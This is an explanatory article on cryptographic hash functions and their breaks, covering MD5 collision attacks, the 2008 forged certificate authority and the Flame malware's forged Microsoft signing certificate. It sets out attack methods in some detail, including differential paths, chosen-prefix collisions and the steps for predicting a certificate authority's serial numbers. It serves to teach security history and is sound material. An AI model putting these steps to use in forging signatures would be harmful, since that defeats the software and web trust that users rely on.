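# Broken cryptographic hash functions and how long cryptographic primitives last

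## How a cryptographic hash function works and how it can fail

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string of bits called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, an ordinary computer can calculate it quickly, and changing one bit of the file gives a digest that looks unrelated. People use digests as fingerprints. If a file's digest matches the one they recorded earlier, they assume the file is unaltered. The best-known hash functions are MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in the early 1990s, and SHA-1, from 1995. MD5 digests are 128 bits long and SHA-1 digests are 160. Researchers have broken both, meaning they can produce two different files with the same digest. The current standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are SHA-2 and SHA-3, two families of hash functions with digests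 of 224 to 512 bits.

### What a digest is for

*One Way Hash Functions and DES* (Merkle, 1990) describes the basic use of a hash function. Someone who already trusts a short digest can fetch the file from any source, however cheap or unreliable, then hash it and compare the result with the digest. In Merkle's example, a one-megabyte document has a 112-bit digest, and only the digest needs to be kept safe. *Hash Woes* (Swimmer and Poritz, 2004) describes how open-source programmers did the same with MD5. They posted the digest of each software release on several public websites, so an attacker who wanted to plant a doctored version had to replace the program and every posted copy of the digest.

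Error-detecting codes do part of this job, and people sometimes confuse them with hash functions. The most common is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which usually gives 32 bits. A program computes it by treating the file's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial, dividing by a fixed polynomial and keeping the remainder. Engineers designed CRCs to detect errors caused by noise. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) assume that bits flip at random and independently. Under that assumption, a well-chosen CRC is certain to detect any error of up to some small number of bits. Data so corrupted that they are essentially random pass a k-bit check with probability 1/2^k, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 bits.

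A CRC does not protect against someone who changes the file on purpose. It is linear, so flipping a given set of bits in the file always flips the same set of bits in the CRC, whatever else the file contains. *Reversing CRC* (Stigge, Plötz and colleagues, 2006) uses this to calculate, without searching, which 32 bits to write at any chosen position in a file to give it any desired CRC.

An AI model's weights are the numbers that, with the program that runs them, determine how the model behaves. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, or about 1.12 trillion bits. Someone could alter any number of those weights and then restore the recorded CRC by overwriting just two neighbouring weights, 32 bits in all. A cryptographic hash function has to make it infeasible to restore the recorded value after such changes.

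### Every digest belongs to many files

A hash function cannot give every file its own digest. SHA-256, the member of the SHA-2 family with 256-bit digests, has 2^256 possible digests, or about 1.2 × 10^77. There are 2^(1.12 trillion) possible 140-gigabyte files, a number with about 337 billion decimal digits. On average, each digest is therefore shared by about 2^(1.12 trillion − 256) files of exactly this size, a number only 77 digits shorter.

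Nearly all of those files are noise, but not all. Suppose an attacker can change only the least significant bit of each weight, which would barely affect the model. That allows 2^(70 billion) variants, and if digests behave like random numbers, about 2^(70 billion − 256) of them have the same SHA-256 digest as the original. The digest's security depends entirely on nobody being able to find one of these variants.

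In practice, calling a hash function collision-resistant means that nobody knows a way to find collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same digest, faster than brute force. It can't mean that no efficient program for finding them exists, because, as Stevens points out in *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*, one always does. Colliding files exist, so a program that simply prints two of them exists too, and the only obstacle is that nobody knows which program it is. A function can therefore stop being collision-resistant without changing, because cryptographers have learned a faster method. Swimmer and Poritz noted in 2004 that nobody had shown collision-resistant hash functions to be possible at all.

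### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

A cryptographic hash function should resist three kinds of attack. In a preimage attack, the attacker has only a digest and looks for any file that matches it. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has a file that somebody else chose and looks for a different file with the same digest. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for two different files with the same digest and is free to choose both.

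*Second Preimages on n-Bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2005) gives the expected number of trials for an n-bit digest as about 2^n for a preimage, 2^n for a second preimage and 2^(n/2) for a collision. These figures are for brute force, which works on any hash function. The first two are about 2^n because each new file the attacker tries has one chance in 2^n of matching the target digest.

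Anyone who can find second preimages can also find collisions, because a file and its second preimage collide. But a method for finding collisions doesn't provide second preimages, because it produces pairs of files that the attacker has made together and doesn't help to match a file that already exists. Merkle called hash functions that resist only second preimages "weak" and those that also resist collisions "strong". A weak function is safe only as long as nobody with a motive to cheat can choose the file. It also becomes less secure as more digests are recorded. If a thousand files have digests on record, an attacker who needs to match any one of them has a thousand times the chance on each try. A strong function avoids both problems, but its digest must be twice as long for the same security.

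### The birthday bound

The doubling comes from the birthday problem. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, although 23 is far below 365. This is because the chance depends on the number of pairs, and 23 people form 253 pairs.

Digests work the same way. An attacker who hashes q different files has about q²/2 pairs to compare. Each pair matches with probability 1/2^n, so the expected number of matches is about q²/2^(n+1). This number is one half when q = 2^(n/2), and it grows with the square of q. Stevens gives the average number of hashes needed to find a match as √(π/2) · 2^(n/2), or about 1.25 times 2^(n/2). In Merkle's example, a 56-bit digest has 72 million billion possible values, but 2^28 files (about 268 million) are enough to make a match likely.

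| Hash function | Digest | Preimage or second preimage, brute force | Collision, brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^160, about 1.5 × 10^48 | 2^80, about 1.2 × 10^24 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77 | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 |

A machine that computes a billion billion (10^18) digests a second would finish the collision work listed in the last column in 18 seconds for MD5, two weeks for SHA-1, and about 11 trillion years for SHA-256.

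The attacker can search with little memory instead of storing all those digests, and can spread the work over many machines. Starting from some value, they hash it, hash the result, and continue until a digest has an easily recognised pattern, such as a long run of zeros. The attacker stores only the start, length and end of this trail. If two trails reach the same digest, they are identical from that point on and finish at the same end. Two trails with the same end therefore contain a collision, which the attacker can locate by rerunning them.

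### Hashing block by block

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-2 share one overall plan, the Merkle-Damgård construction, for which Ralph Merkle and Ivan Damgård independently published security proofs in 1989. SHA-3 uses a different one. The core of the plan is a compression function f, which takes two inputs of fixed size, the running state and one block of the file, and returns a new state. Hashing a file then goes as follows:

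1. Pad the file to a whole number of blocks, and write its original length into the last one.
2. Set the state h_0 to a fixed public starting value.
3. For each block m_i in turn, compute h_i = f(h_(i−1), m_i).
4. Output the final state as the digest.

SHA-256 splits its input into 512-bit blocks, so the 140-gigabyte file makes 2,187,500,000 blocks, plus one for the padding. The compression function consists of many small steps. SHA-1 has 80 steps per block, and each one rotates, combines and adds 32-bit words of the state and the file.

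Merkle and Damgård proved that anyone who finds a collision in the whole hash function has also found one in f. If two different files of equal length have the same digest, the collision in f can be found by working backwards from the end. If the last calls to f had different inputs, those inputs are a collision in f. If they had the same inputs, the states before them were also equal, and the same reasoning applies one block earlier. Since the files differ somewhere, this process must reach a pair of different inputs with equal outputs. If the files have different lengths, the last blocks already differ. Designers can therefore concentrate on making f strong, though the proof doesn't show that f is strong.

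Because the function processes a file block by block, only the current state and the remaining blocks affect the final digest. If two files of equal length reach the same state after some block and are identical from then on, they will have the same digest. Nearly every attack exploits this. An attacker who has found two short colliding strings can append the same content to both, even gigabytes of it, and the resulting files will still collide.

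Long files also make second-preimage attacks easier. Hashing the 140-gigabyte file produces about 2^31 intermediate states. An attacker can try opening blocks until one leads to any of those states, which should take about 2^(256−31) = 2^225 trials, and then copy the rest of the original file. On its own this fails, because the forged file is shorter than the original and the last block contains the length. Kelsey and Schneier solved this by first building an "expandable message", a set of openings of many different lengths that all lead to the same state, and later picking the one that gives the forged file the right length. The strength table in NIST's *Hash Functions* accounts for this attack by subtracting the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks from SHA-256's second-preimage exponent of 256, which leaves 225 for this file. For SHA3-256 the exponent stays at 256 at any length. The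 reduction for SHA-256 has no practical effect, since 2^225 is about 5 × 10^67, and Kelsey and Schneier thought their attack probably endangered no system in use.

### Identical-prefix and chosen-prefix collisions

Attackers who exploit the inner workings of a hash function, and so beat brute force, have produced collisions of two kinds. In an identical-prefix collision both files begin with the same content P. The attacker computes two different strings C1 and C2 such that

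H(P ‖ C1 ‖ S) = H(P ‖ C2 ‖ S),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings together and S is any shared ending. For MD5 the two strings are 128 bytes long and look random. Everything else in the two files is the same.

Identical-prefix collisions can do harm, though many people at first thought they were harmless. An attacker can put both innocent and hostile behaviour in the shared part of a program, with an instruction that picks between them according to the 128 bytes. The two versions of the program then have the same digest but do different things. According to Stevens, researchers used identical-prefix collisions to mislead integrity-checking software in 2004, the year of the first MD5 collision. *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005) nevertheless listed the checking of downloaded files among the uses that collisions do not affect. That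 is true if the person who made the file is honest. If that person is the attacker, a matching digest shows only that the user has one of the two versions.

In a chosen-prefix collision the two files begin with different content, P1 and P2, and the attacker may choose both freely:

H(P1 ‖ C1 ‖ S) = H(P2 ‖ C2 ‖ S).

In a chosen-prefix collision, the two files can be, for example, identity certificates in different names. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, call this kind of collision much more powerful but also much harder to achieve. It is harder because different prefixes leave the hash function's two internal states with a difference the attacker did not plan, whereas after an identical prefix the states are equal and the attacker can introduce a difference of their own design and then cancel it. The attacker first uses a birthday search to find bits to add to each file,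 so that the difference between the states falls within a set they know how to remove. They then remove it piece by piece with a series of specially built pairs of blocks. For SHA-1, Leurent and Peyrin needed nine such pairs.

For MD5, Stevens puts the best identical-prefix attack at about 2^16 evaluations of the function and the best chosen-prefix attack at 2^39, roughly eight million times as many. Brute force takes 2^64 evaluations for either kind of collision.

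Collisions do the most damage through digital signatures. Signature schemes are slow on large inputs, so the signer's software hashes the file and signs only the digest. The signature is therefore also valid for any other file with that digest. Hoffman and Schneier give the standard example: a contractor prepares two colliding contracts, one for $10 and one for $10,000, has the client sign the $10 contract, and later presents the $10,000 contract with the same signature.

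### Theoretical and practical breaks

By the convention that Kelsey and Schneier state, any attack that needs less work than brute force formally breaks the hash function. A theoretical break is a published attack on the full function that beats brute force but that nobody has carried out. A practical break is one that somebody has carried out and shown to work, for instance by publishing two files that anyone can hash and compare. SHA-1 took more than a decade to go from the first to the second. The theoretical attack of 2005 needed about 2^69 evaluations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 needed for brute force, but still too many for anyone to attempt at the time. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* reports an improved attack that was carried out in 2017. It attributes industry's reluctance to replace SHA-1 partly to the belief, in the intervening years, that a real collision was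 out of reach.

Many published attacks target a version of the function with fewer steps, or the compression function alone with a starting state the attacker chooses. An attacker cannot choose the starting state when a real file is hashed. These attacks are neither kind of break, but they serve as warnings about the full function.

Whether an attack is practical depends on how much money and time it takes. Hoffman and Schneier would not call a preimage attack practical if it cost trillions of dollars and took decades, but thought that one taking a few thousand dollars and a few weeks might well be. Attacks also become more practical as computers get cheaper, even if nobody finds a better method. In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin judged that 2^64 operations had come within reach of people other than the NSA or Google. A brute-force search for a collision in any 128-bit digest takes that many operations,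 so MD5's 128-bit digest would now be too short to resist collisions even if its design had no flaw.

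## How MD5 was broken, from the first warnings to a forged certificate authority

Rivest designed MD5 in 1991 to replace MD4, a hash function he had introduced a year earlier. He had built MD4 to be exceptionally fast, and programmers were adopting it sooner than the published analysis justified. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) described MD4 as "at the edge" of what cryptanalysts might break and offered MD5 as a slightly slower function that was much more likely to stay secure.

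### The design of MD5

MD5 cuts each 512-bit block of a file into sixteen 32-bit words, w0 to w15. Its running state is four more 32-bit words, a, b, c and d. The compression function has 64 steps in four rounds of 16, and each round uses all sixteen words of the block in a different order. A step replaces one word of the state:

a ← b + ((a + F(b, c, d) + w + T) <<< s)

Here w is one of the block's words, T is a constant specific to the step, and "<<< s" rotates the 32 bits s places to the left. Additions drop any carry beyond the 32nd bit. F combines b, c and d bit by bit, and each round has its own version. In round one, each bit of b selects the matching bit of either c or d. In round three, F is the exclusive or (XOR) of all three words, so an output bit flips when an odd number of its input bits flip. The four state words swap roles after every step. After step 64, the function adds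 the starting state to the result, word by word, to produce the new state.

MD4 had three rounds. For MD5, Rivest added a fourth, gave every step its own constant, made F less symmetric in round two, changed the order of the words in rounds two and three, and adjusted the rotations. He also made each step add the result of the previous one (the b outside the brackets), which spreads a one-bit change through the state faster.

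Rivest had no proof that MD5 was secure. He conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2^64 operations and matching a given digest about 2^128, the same as brute force. He wrote that the design had been carefully scrutinized, but that it was new and needed more analysis. MD5 was fast on the computers of the time, needed only a short program and was free to use. Rivest also published working code for it. In 1996, Dobbertin's *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* described it as the most frequently implemented hash function in the world.

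### Two warnings about the compression function

By then cryptanalysts had found two flaws. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers published the first in 1993. They found a block that gives the same output from two starting states that differ only in the top bit of each of the four words.

Adding 2^31 to a 32-bit number flips its top bit and changes nothing else, because any carry out of that bit is discarded. For the same reason, two differences of 2^31 add up to zero. Suppose all four state words differ by 2^31 between the two computations. If the top bit of F flips too, its difference cancels the one in a, and the value inside the brackets is the same in both computations. The new word is that value plus b, so it also differs by 2^31, and the pattern continues into the next step. After step 64, the function adds the starting state, whose words also differ by 2^31, and all four differences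 cancel.

In round three the top bit of F always flips. In each of the other 48 steps it flips with probability about one half, so a random block works with probability about 2^-48. Stevens's *Counter-cryptanalysis* gives the same figure. The difference persists from step to step only because of the b outside the brackets, which Rivest added to make MD5 stronger.

As Dobbertin pointed out, this result meant that nobody could still use Merkle and Damgård's proof to argue that MD5 was secure. The proof assumes a compression function without collisions of any kind, including those between different starting states. The result did not bring anyone closer to a collision in MD5 itself, because MD5 starts from the same fixed state for every file.

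Hans Dobbertin, of the German Information Security Agency, found MD5's second flaw in 1996. The year before, he had broken all of MD4 with a method that produced collisions in about a minute on a PC. For MD5 he found two different blocks that give the same output from the same starting state. Finding them took about 10 hours on a Pentium PC. The blocks differ only in message word w14, by 2^9. MD5 uses w14 at steps 15, 26, 36 and 51. Dobbertin arranged the state so that the difference entering at step 26 cancelled what remained from step 15, and the difference entering at step 51 cancelled what remained from step 36. Between steps 27 and 35 the two computations were identical. He wrote each cancellation as a system of equations in the state words, solved both systems, and joined the solutions.

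Dobbertin's attack fell short of a full MD5 collision because it started from a state produced by his calculation, not the fixed one that MD5 uses. He thought that reaching the fixed state would take hard additional work but expected that somebody could do it. He advised programmers to stop building MD5 into signature schemes and to use SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160, a European design with a 160-bit digest, instead.

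Industry still kept using MD5, partly because of the advice it received. In *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, Robshaw (1996) set out the position of RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company for which Rivest had developed MD5. Robshaw also expected full collisions soon and advised against using MD5 in new products that relied on collision resistance. For existing products, he recommended replacing it when "practical and convenient", and thought vendors could probably wait for their normal release cycle. He reasoned correctly that existing signatures were safe, because forging one would take a second preimage, and that uses such as storing hashed passwords did not depend on collision resistance. But companies with MD5 in working products had no deadline for replacing it, the replacements were slower, and no collision was published for another eight years.

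In March 2004 a Canadian company, CertainKey Cryptosystems, launched MD5CRK, a project that used volunteers' computers to search by brute force for an MD5 collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest. The search needed around 2^64 evaluations of the function. The company ended the project that August because a team in China had found a collision by cryptanalysis.

### Wang's attack

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2004) posted their collisions on 17 August, during the Crypto 2004 conference in Santa Barbara. Xiaoyun Wang presented them there, and Rose (2004), who was in the audience, reported in *MD5 collisions?* that the attack worked from any starting state. It therefore gave identical-prefix collisions for any prefix. The team needed less than an hour to find the first collision from a given state and about five minutes for each one after that. Nobody had published a theoretical break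 of MD5's collision resistance before this practical one.

Wang and Hongbo Yu explained the method in 2005. It is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which tracks the difference between two computations. The attacker chooses a small difference between two blocks and works out a differential path, a plan for how that difference should change over the 64 steps to leave a useful difference at the end. The attacker then looks for a pair of blocks that follows the path.

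Wang's two blocks differ in three words. The second block's w4 and w14 are each larger by 2^31, and its w11 is larger by 2^15. The table lists the steps at which MD5 uses these words.

| Word | Difference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w4 | 2^31 | 5 | 24 | 38 | 61 |
| w11 | 2^15 | 12 | 19 | 35 | 62 |
| w14 | 2^31 | 15 | 26 | 36 | 51 |

The path is most complicated in the first 26 steps, where each of the three words enters twice. The differences spread over many bits of the state and must all cancel before step 35. At that step, w11 introduces a difference of 2^15, which the 16-place rotation turns into 2^31, so one state word now differs in its top bit. At step 36, that word flips the top bit of the XOR, the difference in w14 cancels the flip, and the new word gets the 2^31 difference from the word before it. Step 37 passes the difference on again,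 and at step 38 the difference in w4 cancels another flip. All four state words now differ by 2^31, which is den Boer and Bosselaers's pattern. The pattern continues automatically through the rest of round three, and through round four if the right bits flip.

Step 62 uses w11 for the last time and rotates by 10 places, so the difference of 2^15 becomes 2^25. Only two steps remain, so this difference stays, and the first block ends in a near-collision where the two states differ by 2^31 in a and by 2^31 + 2^25 in b, c and d.

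A second pair of blocks removes the difference. It follows a similar path, but this time w11 is smaller by 2^15 instead of larger. Just before the final addition, a differs by 2^31 and the other three words by 2^31 − 2^25. The function then adds the state left by the first block:

(2^31 − 2^25) + (2^31 + 2^25) = 2^32, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

The differences in a cancel as well. The two states are equal, and the files collide.

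### Meeting the conditions

A pair of blocks follows the path only if particular bits of the state have particular values. In round one, for instance, flipping a bit of b changes F only where c and d differ, so an attacker who wants F unchanged needs c and d to agree at that bit. Carries add further conditions, because adding 2^25 flips a single bit if bit 25 is 0 but otherwise causes a carry into the bits above. Stevens counted roughly 300 such conditions in Wang's paths. A random block would meet 300 independent conditions with probability 2^-300, which is far worse odds than brute force.

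Most of the conditions fall in the early steps, and Wang's team met those by construction, using a technique called message modification. Each of the first 16 steps uses a word of the block that no earlier step has used. The attacker can therefore choose the new state word first, with every required bit in place, and solve the step for the block's word:

w = ((new word − b) >>> s) − a − F(b, c, d) − T

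where >>> rotates to the right. This costs almost nothing. After step 16 all sixteen words are fixed, and changing one of them to satisfy a condition in round two would disturb round one. Wang and Yu dealt with some of these later conditions by changing several words together so that the effects on round one cancelled. They left the rest to chance, trying one block after another. They put the work at no more than about 2^39 MD5 evaluations for the first block and 2^32 for the second. Brute force would have taken about 33 million times as much.

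Other researchers soon made the search much faster. Stevens (2006), in *Fast Collision Attack on MD5*, found collisions on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in about a minute for favourable starting states and five minutes for arbitrary ones. Three years later Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues, in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*, reduced the search to about 2^16 evaluations and could find a collision in less than a second on one processor core. Xie, Liu and Feng (2013), in *Fast Collision Attack on MD5*, reached about 2^18 with a different choice of differences between the blocks. They also found collisions that need only one block, using about 2^41 evaluations.

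In *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, Schneier (2004) wrote that the results presented at the 2004 conference mattered a great deal to cryptographers but should not alarm users, and that nobody would soon use them to break digital signatures. He expected practical attacks eventually and called on NIST to hold a competition for a new hash function.

### Chosen-prefix collisions

Forging a signature was still difficult because Wang's attack gave only identical-prefix collisions. Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang ran into this limit in 2005 with certificates, which are short files, digitally signed by an authority, stating that a public key belongs to a particular person or website. They made two certificates with the same MD5 digest, and so the same valid signature, by hiding the colliding blocks inside the public keys, which look random anyway. But the owner's name comes before the key,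 so both certificates had to carry the same name.

In 2007 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger removed this limit with a two-stage method for finding chosen-prefix collisions, which they described in *Chosen-prefix Collisions for MD5 and Colliding X.509 Certificates for Different Identities*.

The first stage is a birthday search. The attacker tries many 96-bit endings for each file until one ending for each leads to a pair of states with a convenient difference, which is zero in a and the same number D in b, c and d. Two states differ in this way exactly when they agree on a, b − c and b − d. These are three 32-bit numbers, so the attacker needs a match on 96 bits instead of 128. The search is expected to take about 2^49 evaluations.

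The second stage removes D with a series of near-collision blocks. It exploits the same feature that left a difference of 2^25 after Wang's first block. A difference in w11 that enters at step 62 ends up equally in b, c and d but not in a, and the attacker can set its size by choosing which bit of w11 to change. Stevens and his co-authors wrote D as a sum of powers of two, some with minus signs, and cancelled one power with each pair of blocks. Each cancellation needs its own differential path, starting from the state the previous block left. Their main advance was a program that constructs these paths automatically.

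Their example needed eight pairs of near-collision blocks, so they added 96 + 8 × 512 = 4,192 bits to each file. They estimated that such a collision usually takes about 2^50 evaluations. This one took about 2^52, partly because of bad luck in the birthday search. The work took about six months on up to 1,200 machines, including volunteers' home computers. It produced two certificates with the same signature, one in the name of Arjen K. Lenstra and one in the name of Marc Stevens.

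Stevens and colleagues described how the same method could defeat checks on software. Common operating systems ignore extra bytes at the end of a program file. An attacker could take a harmless program and a malicious one, append colliding bytes to each, and have the harmless one signed. The signature would also be valid for the malicious program.

For certificates, however, they admitted that they had found no truly convincing attack. The attacker has to know everything that comes before the public key when the computation starts, including the serial number and validity dates, which the authority fills in later. For their demonstration, the researchers had set up their own authority. The colliding blocks also made the keys 8,192 bits long, more than many real authorities would accept. Some authorities kept signing with MD5, either because they thought these obstacles were too great for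 attackers or because they were unaware of the danger.

### The forged certificate authority

In July 2008 the three researchers and four others, including Alexander Sotirov and Jacob Appelbaum, set out to try the attack on a commercial certificate authority. They announced the result that December. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) report in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they collected more than 100,000 website certificates, about 30,000 of them from authorities that Firefox trusted. Four years after Wang's collisions, about 9,000 of those 30,000 still had MD5 signatures, and one company, RapidSSL, had issued 97% of the 9,000.

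The team wanted a certificate that would let them act as a certificate authority. An existing authority can certify another, and browsers then accept whatever the second authority signs. A field in the certificate reads "CA = TRUE" for an authority and "CA = FALSE" for a website. The team planned to buy an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL and copy its signature onto a colliding certificate of their own that read "CA = TRUE".

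RapidSSL's system turned out to be easy to predict. It issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button, so the team could choose the starting time to the second. It also numbered its certificates in sequence. Between a Thursday night and a Sunday night it normally issued 800 to 1,000 of them. The team proceeded as follows:

1. On Thursday night, buy a certificate to learn the current serial number, S.
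2. Over the weekend, compute a collision for a certificate with a number near S + 1,000 and a fixed time on Sunday night.
3. On Sunday evening, buy certificates until the counter stands just below the target, with about 30 seconds to go.
4. Send the prepared request six seconds before the chosen time, and hope that no other customer gets in first.

The collision had to be ready in about three days and fit inside a 2,048-bit key, the largest that RapidSSL accepted, which left room for three near-collision blocks. With the 2007 method, finding a birthday collision that needed only three blocks would have taken about 50 days on the team's hardware. Searching on 64 bits instead of 96 would have been faster but would have needed more than a petabyte of storage. Stevens and colleagues extended the set of differential paths so that one pair of blocks could cancel several powers of two at once, and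 searched on 72 bits, which needed only 30 gigabytes.

The team ran the birthday search on a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles at the Swiss university EPFL. The console's processor was well suited to this kind of arithmetic, and they rated one console as equal to about 40 ordinary processor cores. The search took about 18 hours. Computing the three pairs of blocks took another 3 to 10 hours on a PC, so the team could make up to three attempts in a weekend.

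In the website certificate, the colliding bytes formed part of the public key. Everything after those bytes had to be identical in both certificates, so the forged certificate's own key and "CA = TRUE" had to come before them. In the forged certificate, the team put the colliding bytes and everything after them, including the website certificate's "CA = FALSE", into a comment field that browsers ignore.

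The team's attempts on the first three weekends failed because some certificates came back a second too late and other customers' orders changed the serial numbers. On the fourth weekend, RapidSSL signed a certificate with the predicted serial number, 643015, and the predicted starting time, 7:52:02 on 3 November 2008. By then the team had spent $657 on certificates.

The team could have used the forged certificate to issue certificates for any website, and every common browser would have accepted them, regardless of which authority or hash function the real website used. An attacker who could also redirect a victim's traffic, for example through weaknesses in the domain name system, could have posed as a bank while the browser displayed its usual closed padlock. Revoking the forged certificate would have been difficult, because browsers checked whether a certificate was still valid at an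 address given in the certificate itself, and this one had no room for an address. To prevent misuse, the team dated the certificate to August 2004, so that browsers would reject it as expired, and kept its private key secret.

Four years of warnings had achieved little, but the demonstration got a response within a day; Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped signing RapidSSL certificates with MD5 and promised to stop using it for its other website certificates by the end of January 2009. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, called MD5 "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use" and told developers and website owners to avoid it in any capacity. According to CWI (2012), the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, Microsoft and various governments banned certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures as of 15 January 2009. Microsoft overlooked one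 of its own licensing services, and the makers of the Flame malware exploited the oversight. The team published its software in June 2009, believing that MD5 signatures were no longer in use.

### Second preimages

Sotirov and colleagues told owners of genuine websites with MD5 certificates that they did not need to do anything. Matching an existing certificate would take a second preimage, and a block that someone else wrote is extremely unlikely to satisfy the roughly 300 conditions of a differential path.

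No practical second-preimage attack on MD5 appears to have been published. In 2009 Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki described a theoretical attack that finds preimages with about 2^123.4 evaluations instead of 2^128. For very long files, Kelsey and Schneier's method needs fewer evaluations. Against the MD5 digest of a 140-gigabyte file of AI weights, it should take about 2^(128−31) = 2^97 evaluations. A machine that computed 10^18 of them a second would need about 5,000 years.

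## The Flame malware and its forged Microsoft certificate

Flame was a spying program that infected Windows computers, mostly in the Middle East. It appears to be the first malware that used a chosen-prefix collision. Three groups announced its discovery on 28 May 2012: Iran's computer emergency team, the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, and CrySyS Lab at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. Kaspersky found Flame by accident. Kaspersky's *The Flame* (2012) explains that the UN's International Telecommunication Union had asked the company to find a different program, which was deleting data across the Middle East.

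Flame could log keystrokes, capture the screen, and record through the computer's microphone and camera. Its operators could choose from up to 20 plug-ins for each target, and a full installation took up more than 20 megabytes, unusually large for malware. They picked their targets carefully, and Communications of the ACM put the number at more than 600. The targets included government bodies, companies, universities and individuals, and most of the infections were in Iran. Kaspersky thought Flame had been active since at least 2010. It may be older, since Fillinger (2013) mentions in *Reconstructing the Cryptanalytic Attack behind the Flame Malware* that another security company had seen a file with the name of a Flame component in 2007.

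### How Flame posed as a Windows update

Once Flame was on one computer in a local network, it could spread to the others, including Windows 7 machines with every security patch installed. Kaspersky's analysts at first suspected an undiscovered flaw in Windows. In June 2012, Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* and Kaspersky's *Flame* described what they had found instead:

1. A computer set to configure its connection automatically asks the local network for a machine called "wpad", which can direct its traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server. The infected computer answered with its own address.
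2. It then supplied a configuration file that made it the proxy for Microsoft's update servers. The file listed those servers only by the MD5 digests of their names.
3. When the other computer checked for updates, the infected one sent it a fake update called "Desktop Gadget Platform".
4. The update ran a 28-kilobyte program, which downloaded the main part of Flame from the infected computer and installed it.

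Fillinger and Stevens report in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (2015) that Flame made Windows Update fall back from its normal encrypted connection to an unencrypted one. Windows would still have rejected an update without a valid digital signature that traced back to Microsoft, but Flame's fake update had one. Kaspersky called this "better than any zero-day exploit" (an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

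### Microsoft's licensing certificates

The attackers had signed the update with a certificate in the name "MS". The certificate traced back to the Microsoft Root Authority, which every copy of Windows trusted, through lesser authorities that Microsoft ran for Terminal Services, a product that lets employees log in remotely to a company's Windows server. Each company needs licences for the product. When a company activated its licence server, the server generated a key and automatically requested a certificate from Microsoft. Ryan traced this system back to at least April 1999 in *Flame and Certificate Revocation*.

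Licence servers did not need to sign programs, but Microsoft had not restricted what their certificates could be used for. Reavey (2012), in *Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2718704*, admitted that the service had given customers certificates that could sign code as if it came from Microsoft. The service also still used MD5, which Microsoft had banned other certificate authorities from using in January 2009. Green (2012), in *flame certificates collisions oh my*, reproduced a certificate, dated 10 December 2009, that Microsoft's own root had signed with MD5 for one of the licensing authorities.

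On Windows XP, anyone with a licence server could have signed a fake update without any cryptanalysis. Windows Vista and Windows 7 would have rejected the update, though Microsoft had not planned this. The certificates contained an extension (an extra data field) called "Microsoft Hydra", which was marked "critical", meaning that software must reject the certificate if it doesn't recognise the extension. Windows' code-signature checker did not recognise it. Windows XP ignored the "critical" flag, but later versions enforced it. According to Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012), the attackers needed a collision to remove the extension so that their certificate would work on every version of Windows.

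### Two certificates with one signature

Like the 2008 team, the attackers built two certificates with the same MD5 digest, had Microsoft sign the harmless one, and copied the signature to the other. Fillinger's thesis describes what each certificate contained:

| Part | Genuine certificate | Forged certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and dates | Filled in by Microsoft's server | Chosen by the attackers |
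| Name | Terminal Services LS | MS |
| Public key | 4,072 bits, with the near-collision blocks inside | 2,048 bits, an ordinary key |
| Issuer Unique Identifier | None | The near-collision blocks, then a copy of the rest of the genuine certificate's contents |
| Extensions | Several, including Hydra | None that Windows reads |
| Signature | From Microsoft | The same |

Everything after the near-collision blocks had to be identical in both certificates, so the forged one had to include the Hydra extension too. The attackers hid it in the Issuer Unique Identifier, an obsolete field that Windows ignores. Microsoft's engineers found it there after noticing that a certificate from their own service seemed to have no extensions. The hidden extensions began 281 bytes into the field. The five bytes just before them encode the number 65,537, which is commonly the last part of an RSA public key. Those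 bytes were left over from the key in the genuine certificate, which researchers have never found.

As in 2008, the attackers had to predict the serial number and dates that the authority would fill in. The serial number combined a running count of certificates, a constant, and the number of milliseconds since the server had last restarted. The attackers could predict the count and advance it to the right value by requesting extra certificates, as the 2008 team had done. Matching the milliseconds was much harder. Each certificate revealed the state of the clock, but the crucial request had to reach the server in exactly the right millisecond, and variations in network delay and server workload made that difficult.

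The 2008 team failed on three weekends even with a one-second window. Flame's makers had a shorter window and must have failed many more times, and each failure wasted a collision, because the collision worked for only one serial number. Alexander Sotirov, a member of the 2008 team, estimated that the Flame forgery probably cost 10 to 100 times as much as theirs. He wondered whether the attackers had a much faster collision method or a larger cluster of computers, or had placed a machine close to Microsoft's server to reduce delays. Fillinger points out that a few random bits in the serial number could have made the attack prohibitively hard even with MD5. Microsoft could also have prevented it by having Windows Update accept only certificates from its own separate system.

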